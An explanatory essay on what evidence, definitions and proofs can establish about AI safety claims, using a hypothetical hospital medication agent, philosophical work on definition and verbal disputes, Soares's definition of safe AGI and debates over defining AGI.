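# Standards of proof for AI safety claims, and what changing a definition can establish

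## What does it mean to establish that an AI system is safe?

A standard of proof is the strength of evidence people require to accept a claim. Criminal courts have one for guilt, and mathematicians have a much stricter one for theorems. There is no agreed standard for claims about the safety of artificial intelligence. A company may call its model safe because it passed a set of tests, and a critic may answer that nobody has proved it safe, or that nobody ever could. They may disagree about the model itself, or they may agree on every fact about it and differ over how much evidence is enough or what "safe" means. Logic, engineering and the philosophy of definition provide terms for distinguishing these disagreements.

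### One agent and five blanks

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys an AI agent and puts it in charge of medicine orders. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction. When a doctor types an order, the agent reads the patient's record, checks the drug against allergies and other medicines, works out the dose and sends the order to the pharmacy. The vendor tells the hospital's board that the agent is safe.

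The board cannot yet agree or disagree, because the sentence has no definite meaning until someone specifies five things it leaves out. Here are two ways to specify them.

| Blank | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Which system? | Version 4 of the agent | Version 4 of the agent |
| In what use? | Adult wards, with a pharmacist who checks every order | Adult wards, with no pharmacist |
| Which harms? | Death or permanent injury from a wrong drug or dose | The same, plus any error that lengthens a hospital stay |
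| Over what period? | A trial of one month | One year |
| How unlikely? | Less than a 1% chance of even one such harm | Less than a 1% chance of even one such harm |

Suppose the hospital handles 200,000 orders a year, one order in 100,000 contains an error that would kill or permanently injure the patient, and the pharmacist catches 19 of every 20 such errors. If each order has a probability *p* of harm, and errors occur independently, the chance of at least one harm in *n* orders is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Under reading A, *p* is one in two million and *n* is about 16,700, so the chance is 0.8% and the agent passes. Under reading B, *p* is at least one in 100,000 and *n* is 200,000, so the same agent fails badly, with a chance of about 86% even without counting the lesser errors.

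A much smaller change can also reverse the verdict. If reading A covers a year instead of a month and everything else stays the same, including the pharmacist, the chance of harm rises to about 9.5% and the agent fails. The first blank is the same in both columns, but it matters as soon as the vendor ships an update, because the board's evidence is about version 4 and the wards then run version 5.

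Standards bodies leave these blanks for others to fill. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, defines a safe system as one that does not endanger life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions", which somebody has to define. It also ties reliability to a given time interval and given conditions. The most explicit wording on the fifth blank comes from older branches of engineering. An entry by IEC, the international body for electrical standards, defines the safety of an energy storage system as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and adds that people should define what is intolerable case by case. Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013), from the same body's online dictionary, describes tolerable risk as risk that is acceptable in a given context, based on the current values of society.

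Engineers therefore cannot fill in the fifth blank by examining the machine. Someone has to choose a value before whether the agent meets it can be a matter of fact. A board could choose zero, but an early edition of the ISO/IEC safety guide states that "there can be no absolute safety". A hospital that insisted on zero would have to stop giving medicines, whether or not it used the agent.

### Being safe and being known to be safe

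The arithmetic above assumed an error rate of one in 100,000. We could choose that number because the case is invented, but nobody in the boardroom knows the agent's actual error rate.

The forum essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that a model is unsafe if a company releases it without stating what it is safe for or checking it against a relevant standard. Several commenters objected. One said that a car containing a metal rod that meets a safety standard would be just as safe if nobody had ever written the standard. Another pointed out that people talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is dangerous, though no standard exists for bears. The writer partly conceded, and suggested changing the title to refer to what people can reasonably *claim* to be safe.

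The commenters were right about what makes a safety claim true, and the writer was right about when someone may assert it. Whether reading A is true of the agent depends on the agent, the pharmacist and the patients, but whether anyone knows it depends on the evidence. An agent can be safe when nobody has grounds for saying so, and using it then would still be reckless, as the commenter with the rod also thought. People who confuse truth with knowledge may wrongly infer that an agent is unsafe because nobody has shown that it is safe, or that it is safe because nobody has given a reason to think it unsafe. The writer complained that people who build AI models reason in the second way.

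### Burden and standard of proof

Suppose two patients fall ill during the trial month, and the doctors cannot agree whether the agent's orders had anything to do with it. Whether the agent stays then depends on who has the burden of proof, meaning who must supply the evidence and so loses if it is inconclusive. The agent is removed if the vendor has the burden, but stays if the burden is on the pharmacists who want it gone.

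The standard of proof is separate from the burden of proof. A board could require the vendor to show that a system is safe but accept a signed letter as proof, or require the pharmacists to show that it is dangerous but accept a single well-documented near miss. Under a conservative standard, people accept a system as safe only on strong evidence. Under a permissive standard, they accept it on weaker evidence, or unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. How high the board should set the standard depends on how much harm would come from accepting a dangerous system and how much from rejecting a safe one.

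The standard of proof is separate from the fifth blank, though the two are easy to confuse because both can be percentages. If a board must be 95% sure that the chance of harm is less than 1%, the 1% is part of the claim and the 95% is the standard for accepting it. A board can be strict about one and lax about the other. For example, it might demand a chance of harm below one in a million but accept the vendor's word as proof.

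### Proof, evidence and refutation

The strictest support for a claim is deductive proof, an argument whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. For example, if the agent's software blocks every dose above the maximum in its dose table, and this dose is above that maximum, then the software blocks this dose. Further evidence could not strengthen that inference, but it could show that a premise is false, perhaps because the program on the ward differs from the one the engineers studied.

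Logicians call an argument "valid" if its conclusion follows from its premises. In *Definition*, the philosopher Hitchcock considers this an unlucky choice of word, since in ordinary speech a valid argument is one with some merit. He gives the example of arguing that pigs fly because every winged animal can fly and pigs are winged. The conclusion follows, but the argument is worthless because its premises are false. He recommends "deductively valid" for the logician's sense. A board that hears of a "valid proof" of safety should therefore ask whether the premises are true.

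Most of the evidence a hospital can gather, such as a month without injuries, is inductive, meaning that it supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Rudolf Carnap, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, distinguished two meanings of "the evidence confirms the hypothesis", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains both in terms of probability. *P*(*H*) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and *P*(*H* | *E*) is its probability given the evidence.

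- Incremental confirmation: *P*(*H* | *E*) is greater than *P*(*H*). The evidence adds some support.
- Absolute confirmation: *P*(*H* | *E*) is greater than a threshold that somebody has fixed. The hypothesis is now probable enough.

The board thinks it equally likely that the agent has the error rate in the example above or a rate ten times as high. Under reading A, the chance of a month without serious injury was about 99% in the first case and 92% in the second. After such a month, the probability that the agent has the lower rate rises from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.92), or about 52%. The clean month confirms the vendor's claim incrementally, but the probability is still far below a threshold of 95%.

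The distinction also settles part of the dispute over the forum essay, which had called it meaningless to check a model's safety where no standard of safety exists. A commenter replied that ARC, a research group, had tried and failed to get OpenAI's GPT-4 to do dangerous things, and that this failure was surely some evidence that such behaviour is hard to bring about. The commenter was right in the incremental sense, but whether the failure was *enough* evidence is a question about absolute confirmation, which nobody can answer without a threshold.

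Evidence can also count against some claims. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "No order will kill a patient this month" is falsifiable because one such death would refute it. A single death is compatible with "The chance of a death this month is below 1%", but a second and a third would make that claim very hard to believe. The usual remedy is to decide beforehand which results would lead the board to give up the claim.

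If the five blanks are left empty, no result could refute the safety claim, because the vendor could answer each injury by saying he had a different use or harm in mind. The essay's title is therefore partly right, since someone who has no idea what would make a system unsafe claims nothing by calling it safe. But a rough idea of failure is enough to give the word some meaning, which is a lower bar than the essay's discussion of standards suggests. As one commenter observed, nearly everybody would call a system unsafe if it killed most life on earth, and nobody needs a technical document to say so. Deciding whether a particular agent should handle a particular ward's morphine usually takes a more precise definition.

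### Checking against the document and checking against the need

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Validation means checking whether the system meets the real need. NIST's definition of validation, borrowed from an international quality standard, refers to the requirements "for a specific intended use or application".

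The hospital agent could pass the first and fail the second. Its specification includes a rule that it must never order a dose above the maximum in the dose table. Engineers test whether the code obeys this rule, or even prove that it does. But the table lists doses only for adults, and one night the adult ward admits a small child because the children's ward is full. The agent follows its specification and orders a dose that is within the limit but several times too large for the child.

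The essay's example is again a metal rod, which a manufacturer might rate for a certain load and temperature range over a certain time. Testing these ratings shows whether the rod passes or fails for a given application. One commenter correctly pointed out that a rod that meets the standard is safe only if the standard is reasonable, and that trying to define "reasonable" ends either in informal judgement or in trying to formalise everything. Verification can therefore be exact while validation still depends on somebody's understanding of the world outside the document.

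Another commenter doubted that the rod is a fair model for AI, since a few numbers describe nearly everything a rod will do, whereas developers released large language models before anyone had worked out what they were for. The essay's reply was that cars are complicated too and still have clear safety tests. That reply works better for the hospital agent than for a general chatbot, because the agent has one job and a pharmacist could write down a good part of what it must never do. But the language model inside it can still read and produce almost any text, so there is no obvious end to the ways it might go wrong.

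### Kinds of definition

The board will eventually argue about what words mean. People do several different things when they define a word, and the differences matter because each kind of definition is open to a different objection.

A **lexical definition** reports how people already use a word. For example, when engineers say that a language model "hallucinates", they mean that it presents something false as fact. By this definition, the hospital agent would hallucinate if it invented a penicillin allergy. A lexical definition can be false, and Hitchcock treats it as a hypothesis about usage that fails if it is too broad or too narrow. Defining "hallucination" as "any wrong output" would be too broad, since engineers do not use the word for a failed login.

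The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) also notes that a definition with no actual counterexamples may still have possible ones. If every medicine agent so far had been harmless when a pharmacist checked its orders and harmful otherwise, the definition "a safe agent is one with a pharmacist" would fit every known case. It would still be a poor account of what people mean by "safe", because a pharmacist could approve every order unread. Possible counterexamples matter because people use the word "safe" to decide about cases that have not happened yet.

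A **stipulative definition** is a decision to use a word in a stated sense. The vendor's contract might read, "In this agreement, 'critical order' means an order for any of the forty drugs in Appendix B." Nobody can refute this, because it is neither true nor false. Hitchcock gives several ways it can still be a bad decision. It may be vague or create a contradiction. The person who makes it may lack the authority to bind anyone else, or may later use the word in its ordinary sense in the same document. What a stipulation about "safe" could prove about actual patients is a separate question.

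Hitchcock also warns against giving a familiar word a technical sense that will mislead outsiders, and his example, the word "reliable", applies to AI. In the theory of psychological testing, a reliable test gives the same result each time, so a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable. NIST defines a reliable system as one that performs as required, without failure. If the hospital agent gave the same wrong dose of insulin every time, it would be reliable by the psychologists' definition but not by NIST's, and a board member who read "highly reliable" in a brochure would assume that the doses were right.

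A **precising definition** takes a vague word in current use and narrows it. For example, hospital policy may require "human oversight" of the agent, and the board may define this as a pharmacist looking at each order for at least ten seconds before release. Philosophy Pages' *Definition and Meaning* explains that such a definition has two parts, which can go wrong separately. The part that follows existing usage has to be correct, and it would not be if the board counted a log file that nobody opens as oversight. The part that draws the line has to serve its purpose, and ten seconds may be too short to catch anything. In Hitchcock's example, a court had banned segregated schools, and a school superintendent counted a school as segregated if more than 80% of its pupils belonged to one minority race. A parent at a school with 78% could fairly object to the cut-off without claiming that the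 superintendent had misunderstood the word "segregated".

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described the **persuasive definition** in 1938. The speaker changes what a familiar word describes but keeps its strong emotional charge, in order to redirect the listener's attitude. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, a page from a French research laboratory, retells Stevenson's example. A says that a mutual friend lacks culture, since he has little education and few literary references. B replies that the man is deeply cultured, because he has imagination and originality. Both approve of culture, but B has redefined it to fit the friend. The hospital's vendor does the same if he sells the fastest agent on the market and tells the board that *real* safety means never keeping a patient waiting for medicine. So does an opponent who says that a *truly* safe system is one whose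 every step a human can explain, knowing that no language model meets that standard.

Aberdein (1997) argues in *Persuasive Definition* that persuasive definitions can be legitimate, and his case is stronger than the opposing view in Philosophy Pages that they never are. His example is a remark attributed to Gandhi, that a victory counts as one only if the defeated side does not hate the victor. The remark changes the meaning of "victory" without misleading anyone. Aberdein requires the speaker to make plain which theory the new meaning comes from and to justify the change, including why the new sense should have the old word instead of a new one. Delays do kill patients, so the vendor could try to meet this condition by arguing that the board's idea of safety wrongly ignored delays. But if he presents his proposal as what everyone already means by "safety", he is in effect giving a false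 lexical definition. Hitchcock finds the novelist Ayn Rand doing this when she gives "concern with one's own interests" as the dictionary meaning of "selfishness". The dictionaries he consults describe concern for oneself alone, or ahead of other people.

**Explication** is Carnap's name for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that serves the same purpose better. He wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple, all of which are matters of degree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the astronomers' 2006 definition of "planet" as an uncontroversial example. The definition kept most of the old usage, made the boundary clear and excluded Pluto. Carnap noticed that scientific concepts often develop from a plain adjective to a comparison and then to a number, as from "warm" to "warmer" to a temperature. Researchers could develop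 "safe" in the same way, first into "safer than" and then into "deaths and permanent injuries per 100,000 medicine orders", and then compare agents across many hospitals. Brun (2015) would reserve "explication" for work with a theoretical purpose like this one, and distinguish it from making a word more exact for purely practical reasons, as the board did with its ten-second rule.

An explication cannot be incorrect in the way a dictionary entry can, because the old concept was too vague for anything to match it exactly. But it can be a poor replacement if it is less useful than its rivals or loses what people cared about in the old word. The philosopher Peter Strawson raised a harder objection to Carnap's whole method. He argued that an exact substitute doesn't help someone puzzled by an everyday concept, because it changes the subject. Carnap replied that many such puzzles exist only because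 ordinary language is imprecise, and disappear once the language improves. That reply only partly meets the objection in the case of "safe", because a patient who asks whether the agent is safe may not be confused about anything. Giving her a figure per 100,000 orders answers her question only if the figure includes the harms she fears.

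## Can redefining "safe" settle a dispute about safety?

The hospital board is tired of arguing about whether the agent is safe, so the vendor suggests that the contract define a safe agent as one that passes test set T. The set contains 1,000 medicine orders for which pharmacists have worked out the right answers. Version 4 of the agent gets all 1,000 right, so it is indisputably safe under the contract. Whether the board has learned anything about its patients depends on what a stipulative definition can prove.

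### Two conditions on a stipulation

Anil Gupta's entry on definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two conditions that logicians place on a stipulative definition.

**Eliminability** means that a reader can rewrite every sentence containing the new word as an equivalent sentence without it. The vendor's definition meets this condition, because "The hospital will buy only safe agents" becomes "The hospital will buy only agents that pass T". If the definition were only that any agent that passes T is safe, it would not meet the condition, because Version 3 did not pass T and nobody could tell from the contract whether "Version 3 is safe" was true.

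People sometimes define a word for a limited range of cases and then stipulate what it means in the rest. Mathematicians normally leave division by zero undefined, but they can stipulate that any number divided by zero is zero. As Gupta's entry notes, some sentences then become true merely as a by-product of the stipulation. Similarly, if a contract treats every later update as having passed T, then "Version 5 is safe" is true before anyone has tested version 5.

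**Non-creativity** means that a definition does not let anyone prove anything new in sentences that lack the defined word. Gupta, like most logicians, calls this conservativeness, and explains that a mere stipulation should not establish new things about the moon, for example. If L is the language before the definition, and L⁺ is L with the new word and its definition added, then any sentence of L that is provable in L⁺ must already be provable in L.

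A short proof shows that the vendor's definition meets this condition.

1. Suppose someone uses the definition to prove a sentence A, and A does not contain the word "safe".
2. Go through the proof and replace "is safe" with "passes T" everywhere.
3. The ordinary logical steps are still correct, because they never depended on which property the word stood for. The definition itself has turned into "an agent passes T if and only if it passes T", which is true by logic alone.
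4. The last line is still A, because A never contained the word.
5. So there is a proof of A that does not use the definition.

Now let A be "Version 4 will not kill a patient this year". The board could not prove A from the test results before it signed the contract, because an agent can get all 1,000 orders right and still kill someone with the next one. For instance, T might include no orders for children. Signing the contract does not make A provable from the same results.

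Some sentences that look like definitions break the rule. Suppose the contract had read, "Every agent that passes T is safe, and no safe agent harms a patient." The two clauses imply that no agent that passes T harms a patient. This conclusion does not contain the word "safe", and nobody could have proved it before those clauses were added. The vendor would be making a prediction in the form of a definition, and would need to give the board evidence for it.

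Defining a name can cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. In classical logic, as Gupta's entry explains, one may define a name by a description only after proving that exactly one thing fits the description. For example, "Let the safe dose of penicillin be the largest dose above zero that harms nobody" assumes that such a dose exists, but there is none if some patients are allergic to the smallest trace.

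### The missing premise

The board wants to know whether version 4 will harm patients. Here is the vendor's argument in full.

1. Version 4 passes T. (test result)
2. An agent is safe if and only if it passes T. (definition)
3. So version 4 is safe. (from 1 and 2)
4. An agent that passes T will rarely harm a patient. (bridge premise)
5. So version 4 will rarely harm a patient. (from 1 and 4)

A bridge premise is the factual claim that links a defined property, here passing T, to the absence of harm. The conclusion follows from the test result and the bridge premise alone. Deleting lines 2 and 3 would not weaken the argument, because the definition only gives passing T a shorter name.

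The bridge premise needs its own evidence, so the board would have to find out how agents that pass T behave on real wards. If 30 other hospitals had used such agents for a year and 29 had seen no serious injury, that would support the premise, while serious injuries at 12 of them would count heavily against it. Another perfect score on T would only confirm that the agent passes. The board should also ask where the 1,000 orders came from. If pharmacists collected them on weekday mornings, they may not represent the orders placed on a Saturday night. If the vendor's engineers trained the agent on those orders, a perfect score might only show that it had memorised the answers.

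People often leave out the bridge premise and rely on the word "safe" instead. For example, the vendor might argue: "Version 4 is safe. A hospital with a safe agent doesn't need a pharmacist to check its orders. So this hospital doesn't need a pharmacist to check its orders."

If "safe" means "passes T" in both places, then version 4 is safe, but nobody has given a reason to believe that a safe agent needs no pharmacist. If "safe" means "very unlikely to harm a patient", it is reasonable that a safe agent needs no pharmacist, but nobody has shown that version 4 is safe. The argument seems convincing only to a listener who switches from the contract's sense to the ordinary sense halfway through. This mistake is called equivocation, and it doesn't require dishonesty. A nurse may read "safe" on a poster without ever having seen the definition on page 3 of the contract.

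Critics of the agent can make the same mistake. A critic who defines "safe" as "mathematically proved to be harmless" may correctly conclude that version 4 is not safe. If he then warns the nurses that an unsafe agent is about to hurt their patients, he also needs the bridge premise that agents without such a proof usually hurt people.

### Banning the word

The hospital's chief pharmacist says that version 4 is not safe, and the finance director says that it is. Before they spend money on evidence, they should find out whether they disagree about anything besides the word. A verbal dispute is a disagreement that rests on how people use a word and not on the facts. *Verbal Disputes*, by the philosopher Chalmers, opens with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going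 round" means being north, then east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side and then behind it. The dispute ends once people see that the answer depends on which meaning they use.

Asking each side for a definition may not work, because people often cannot define words they use correctly. Chalmers therefore proposes a "method of elimination" that does not depend on definitions.

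1. Ban the disputed word, preferably with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one. As a rough guide, it is part of the original one if agreeing on the new sentence would lead reasonable people to agree on the old one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was at least partly about something real, and the two sides can argue about the new sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was almost certainly verbal.

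With "safe", "dangerous" and "harmless" banned, the pharmacist might say, "If nobody checks its orders, this agent will give someone a fatal dose within a year." If the finance director denies this, they disagree about a fact and can look for evidence. But they agreed all along if he replies, "Of course it would. I was assuming you'd be checking them."

A variant, which Chalmers calls the subscript gambit, replaces the disputed word with two new ones. Let "safe-1" mean "passes T", and let "safe-2" mean "has less than a 1% chance of killing or permanently injuring anyone in a year". Both sides agree that version 4 is safe-1. The finance director thinks every safe-1 agent is also safe-2, and the pharmacist doubts it. They are now arguing about the bridge premise, which was hidden when they used the single word "safe".

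Suppose they also agree that version 4 is safe-1 but not safe-2, but still argue about whether it is *really* safe. Chalmers doubts that anything important is left to settle, except how people use the word, which a survey could reveal. He suggests asking what role the property should play, and then which property can play it. If the board wants to use the property to decide when a pharmacist can stop checking orders, passing T is a poor candidate, and the injury rate measured without a pharmacist is a much better one.

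The method can also expose false agreement. The vendor and the board may both sign a statement that "the agent must be safe", even though the vendor means that it passes the test and the board means that it won't harm patients. They may not notice the difference until someone is hurt.

Chalmers allows for one kind of exception. In a language whose only moral word was "good", banning that word would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. He thinks such cases are rare in English and arise only with very basic concepts. Without the word "safe", people can still talk about deaths, doses and probabilities. But if they agree on those and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable, they may have to state their disagreement using the word "should", which may have no simpler replacement.

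Vermeulen (2013), in *Words Matter*, finds a fault in the rough guide in step 2, because one word can cover several disagreements. The pharmacist and the finance director might come to agree about fatal doses and still reasonably disagree about whether the agent is safe, because only one of them thinks a hacker could get into it. The board should therefore keep looking for others after it finds one real disagreement.

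### When a rule contains the word

Suppose the hospital has a rule that safe agents may work at night without a pharmacist. The board members agree that version 4 passes T and that, working unchecked at night, it would seriously injure about one patient every two years. They still argue about whether it is "safe". They predict the same behavior from the agent, so banning the word would reveal no factual disagreement between them. The argument still matters because its outcome decides whether a pharmacist will be there to stop such injuries.

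Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this kind of argument a metalinguistic negotiation. Each speaker uses a word in a certain way and thereby urges others to do the same. In one of their examples, two cooks taste the same chili, and one calls it spicy while the other says it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, but cooks usually stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy, so their argument over the word helps decide whether to add more.

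Plunkett and Sundell use the word "torture" to show how much can depend on the choice of a definition. A 2002 US Justice Department document limited the word to pain at the level that accompanies death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important body function. A speaker who uses it that way while discussing prisoners, and so denies that waterboarding is torture, conveys that waterboarding is acceptable in the relevant sense. Plunkett and Sundell consider that claim well worth arguing about, even if the two sides mean different things by "torture" and neither has said anything false in their own sense.

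Chalmers accepts that words matter in such cases, and mentions laws, contracts, and the words "torture" and "terrorism". His method is meant for people who care about the facts rather than the word. The board can use it to learn that no facts about the agent are in dispute, but must still decide about the night shift.

Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The hospital example supports at least her claim that they are not necessary. The board could delete "safe" from the rule and write that an agent may work at night without a pharmacist if it would cause no more than one serious injury in a set number of years. The members would then argue about the number of years. They would still have the same disagreement about what to risk, without negotiating over the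 meaning of a word. This is usually the better way to argue, because the members can see what they are voting for.

The board cannot stop using the word "safe" where it appears in a law or in somebody else's contract, and other people in the hospital will go on using it anyway. Vermeulen makes a similar objection to Chalmers's method, arguing that it can clear up one conversation while the wider debate continues in the same unclear terms. In her example, one philosopher uses "terrorism" for political violence against non-combatants, and another uses it for political violence meant to spread fear in a wider community. Each can explain what he means, but somebody still has to decide which distinctions the public debate needs. She recommends using an updated form of Carnap's explication to decide this.

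### Soares and the billion deaths

Some people who write about AI use "safe" in a much weaker sense than usual. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, calls an artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. An AGI is, roughly, an AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Soares follows his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that an AGI built with present techniques would almost certainly kill everyone, and that nearly all the difficulty is in bringing the risk below near-certainty.

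In everyday speech, a safe machine is unlikely to seriously harm anybody. An AGI with a 40% chance of killing two billion people would be safe by Soares's definition, although the expected number of deaths is 800 million. Taken literally, the definition would also cover an AGI that was certain to kill 900 million people and no more.

Splitting "safe" into separate terms removes one common misunderstanding. When Soares says that nobody is close to knowing how to build a safe AGI, he doubts that anyone can get the risk of a billion deaths down to even 50%, but a listener may think he is demanding perfection. Because his threshold is so lenient, calling an AGI "safe" in his sense is a weak claim, and calling it "not safe" is an extremely strong one. A listener who assumes the everyday sense will find the first claim too reassuring and the second not nearly alarming enough.

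Soares also leaves proof and certainty out of the definition. He doubts anyone will be able to prove much about such systems, and says people are wrong to think proofs were a key part of MIRI's strategy. The 50% threshold is part of the claim, not a standard of proof, so two people could accept his definition and still disagree about how sure a developer must be that the risk is below 50%.

He adds that the AGI must be useful enough to end the period in which some other developer could destroy the world with an AGI of its own. Without this condition his definition would be too easy to meet, since in his view people can already build AI systems that will not destroy the world. An optimist might say that a safe AGI is easy to build, because one can lock it in a box and ignore everything it writes. Soares need not dispute what the optimist believes about the box. Once they ban the word "safe,"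 they can ask whether anyone knows how to build an AGI that could end this period with no more than an even chance of killing a billion people. They may well disagree about this engineering question.

Soares justifies stopping at 50% with what is in effect a bridge premise. He expects that anyone who could get the risk from a useful AGI below 50% could also get it much lower without great difficulty. He compares this to a probabilistic circuit, a computation that makes random choices, which gives the right answer 51% of the time. Engineers can run it repeatedly and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, the majority will be right 99% of the time with about 13,500 runs.

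If AGI worked in a similar way, a system that was safe in Soares's sense could soon be made safe in roughly the everyday sense, and the difference would matter little. But majority voting works only because the runs err independently and a wrong answer does no damage. Copies of one AGI might all share the same flaw, and if the first deployment killed a billion people, later ones could not undo the harm. Soares means the comparison loosely, to illustrate how hard the remaining work would be, and he may still be right about that. His definition makes his pessimism much clearer, but it gives no reason to believe his bridge premise. He seems to understand the limits of the label, since he would give up the term "AI safety" if it led researchers to mistake an easy problem for the hard one.

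### Manheim and the metal rod

Chalmers's test also helps with the dispute about the metal rod in the comments on David Manheim's forum essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*. Stated without the word "safe", Manheim's complaint is that companies release AI models without deciding what would count as failure. The commenter's point is that a rod will carry the same load whether or not anyone has written a standard. Each could accept the other's claim. Manheim agreed, when another commenter put it to him, that some things are safe even when we don't know that they are. That part of the dispute was verbal, because Manheim was using "safe" to mean "known to be safe".

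The essay also called a model unsafe if it had not passed a relevant standard before release. A commenter answered that a simple web page he might write would be unsafe by that definition. Calling the page unsafe would not make it harmful. To conclude that something "unsafe" in Manheim's sense is likely to hurt people, one needs the premise that things released without passing a relevant standard tend to hurt people. That premise is false for simple web pages, and although it may well be true for powerful AI models, someone has to show that it is.

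Another commenter asked how anyone could discuss whether a standard is good enough if it is incoherent to say that an unsafe system might pass it. This is a serious objection. If "safe" means "meets the standard", eliminability lets us replace the word with its definition, so "Some systems that meet the standard are unsafe" becomes "Some systems that meet the standard do not meet the standard", which is a contradiction. Even if the standard is bad, its critics can no longer say so by calling systems that meet it unsafe. They need a sense of "safe" that does not depend on the standard, such as "does not injure people".

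Manheim eventually accepted that a safety claim can rest on an informal idea of failure, as long as it is concrete. Without one, he said, calling a system safe is like calling it "qwrgz", and a listener can only ask what the word means. His revised title amounts to the claim that a system can be called safe in some specific way only if someone could reasonably claim that it is unsafe in that way. The new version settles the argument about the rod, but it does not show which models are dangerous or what a good standard would contain. Manheim's original complaint was a factual one, that companies call their models safe without any idea of what could go wrong, and the new version does not show whether they do.

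A commenter argued that standards for AI are impossible and also unnecessary, since other industries have had standards and still drifted into failure. Manheim replied that this shows only that standards are not sufficient. Their disagreement was about more than the word "safe", because without it they could still disagree about whether AI systems would cause fewer accidents if companies had to write down in advance what counts as failure. The commenter's remarks favour Manheim on this question, since he granted that checklists reliably reduce the number of incidents, though never to zero. He suggested calling any such document an "AI safety baseline standard", so that companies could not advertise a system as safe merely because it complied. The name is meant to prevent the kind of equivocation that the hospital's vendor relied on.

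### Different verdicts on AGI

The word "AGI" causes similar trouble. Aguilera Briones (2026) tested one claim against several definitions in a June preprint, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. The claim was that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. It is a composite of arguments common between 2023 and 2025, not a quotation.

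| What the definition measures | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on a chosen set of tasks | Can be true, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Google DeepMind's levels of depth and breadth | Only "Emerging AGI", the lowest level |
| The full range of a well-educated adult's mental abilities | False, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
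| Efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks | False, since the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of puzzles that people find easy |

Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and says independent checks are still needed. The evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, and later systems do much better on similar puzzles, so some of the verdicts may have changed. But a system can meet one definition and not another even when everyone agrees about what it can do.

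The composite claim also owes some of its appeal to equivocation. Aguilera Briones points out that it uses an easy test, better results on selected tasks, but that its mention of a well-educated adult suggests the much harder test of matching such a person in every area. Similarly, the 2026 report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to different definitions, while accepting that there are real factual disputes as well. Chalmers would call the disagreement over timing partly verbal.

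Banning the word would help the forecasters, but not the parties to a contract that contains it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes an agreement under which Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, would not benefit from any AGI OpenAI produced. Leaked documents reportedly tied the definition to $100 billion. Elon Musk has claimed in court filings against OpenAI that its GPT-4 models were already a form of AGI. Because so much can depend on the definition, Aguilera Briones wants any proposed one to come with a record of who wrote it, who profits from it and who may revise it. A judge's ruling on what "AGI" means in a contract may decide who gets the money, but it would not establish what GPT-4 can do.

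## What does a mathematical proof establish about an AI system?

Calling version 4 of the agent safe gave the hospital's board no new information about its patients. Another vendor might offer more, such as a mathematical proof. A proof is the strongest support a claim in pure mathematics can have, but a claim about an AI system also concerns a machine and the people around it.

### What counts as a proof

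Logicians define a proof as a list of statements, each of which either is an axiom (a starting assumption) or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A person or a computer can check such a list line by line without understanding what it is about. Working mathematicians usually write less detailed arguments for other experts, who trust that somebody could fill in the small steps.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematics is reliable because of what mathematicians do with a proof after it is written. People come to trust a theorem by explaining it to colleagues, proving it again by other means and using it in new places. Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map was published in 1879, and Heawood found the flaw only eleven years later. In another case, American and Japanese topologists announced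 contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group began to doubt its result only after a third group had reached the American answer in a different way.

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification. De Millo and colleagues predicted that it would fail because nobody treats these proofs the way mathematicians treat theirs. They argued that a verification is a very long chain of dull steps that nobody explains to a colleague, so people can only believe it blindly or not at all.

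Much of this objection no longer holds now that computers can check proofs. The physicist Tegmark (2023) points out in *Provably Safe AI* that a program of about 350 lines can check a proof of any length. Experts can examine those lines as closely as they would a famous theorem, then rely on them to check proofs that no human will read. A *Letter to the Editor* in the journal that published the 1979 paper also complained that the paper attacked a version of verification that only naive people believed in, though it admitted there were quite a few of them.

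The checker cannot establish whether the specification is the right one. De Millo and colleagues begin their paper with a question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who asked how anybody would show that a precise definition of correctness matches a vague intuitive feeling for it. A checker would not have detected that the hospital agent's dose table left out children. People have to read and argue about the specification, so the social process still matters for that part of the work.

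### Programs and machines

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program verification* (1988). He accepted that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is a method considered purely as a logical structure. But a program running on a computer causes physical events, and he held that no deduction can establish how it will behave. In his view, the phrase "program verification" relies on using "program" to mean both. He wrote that verification is "not even a theoretical possibility" as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance.

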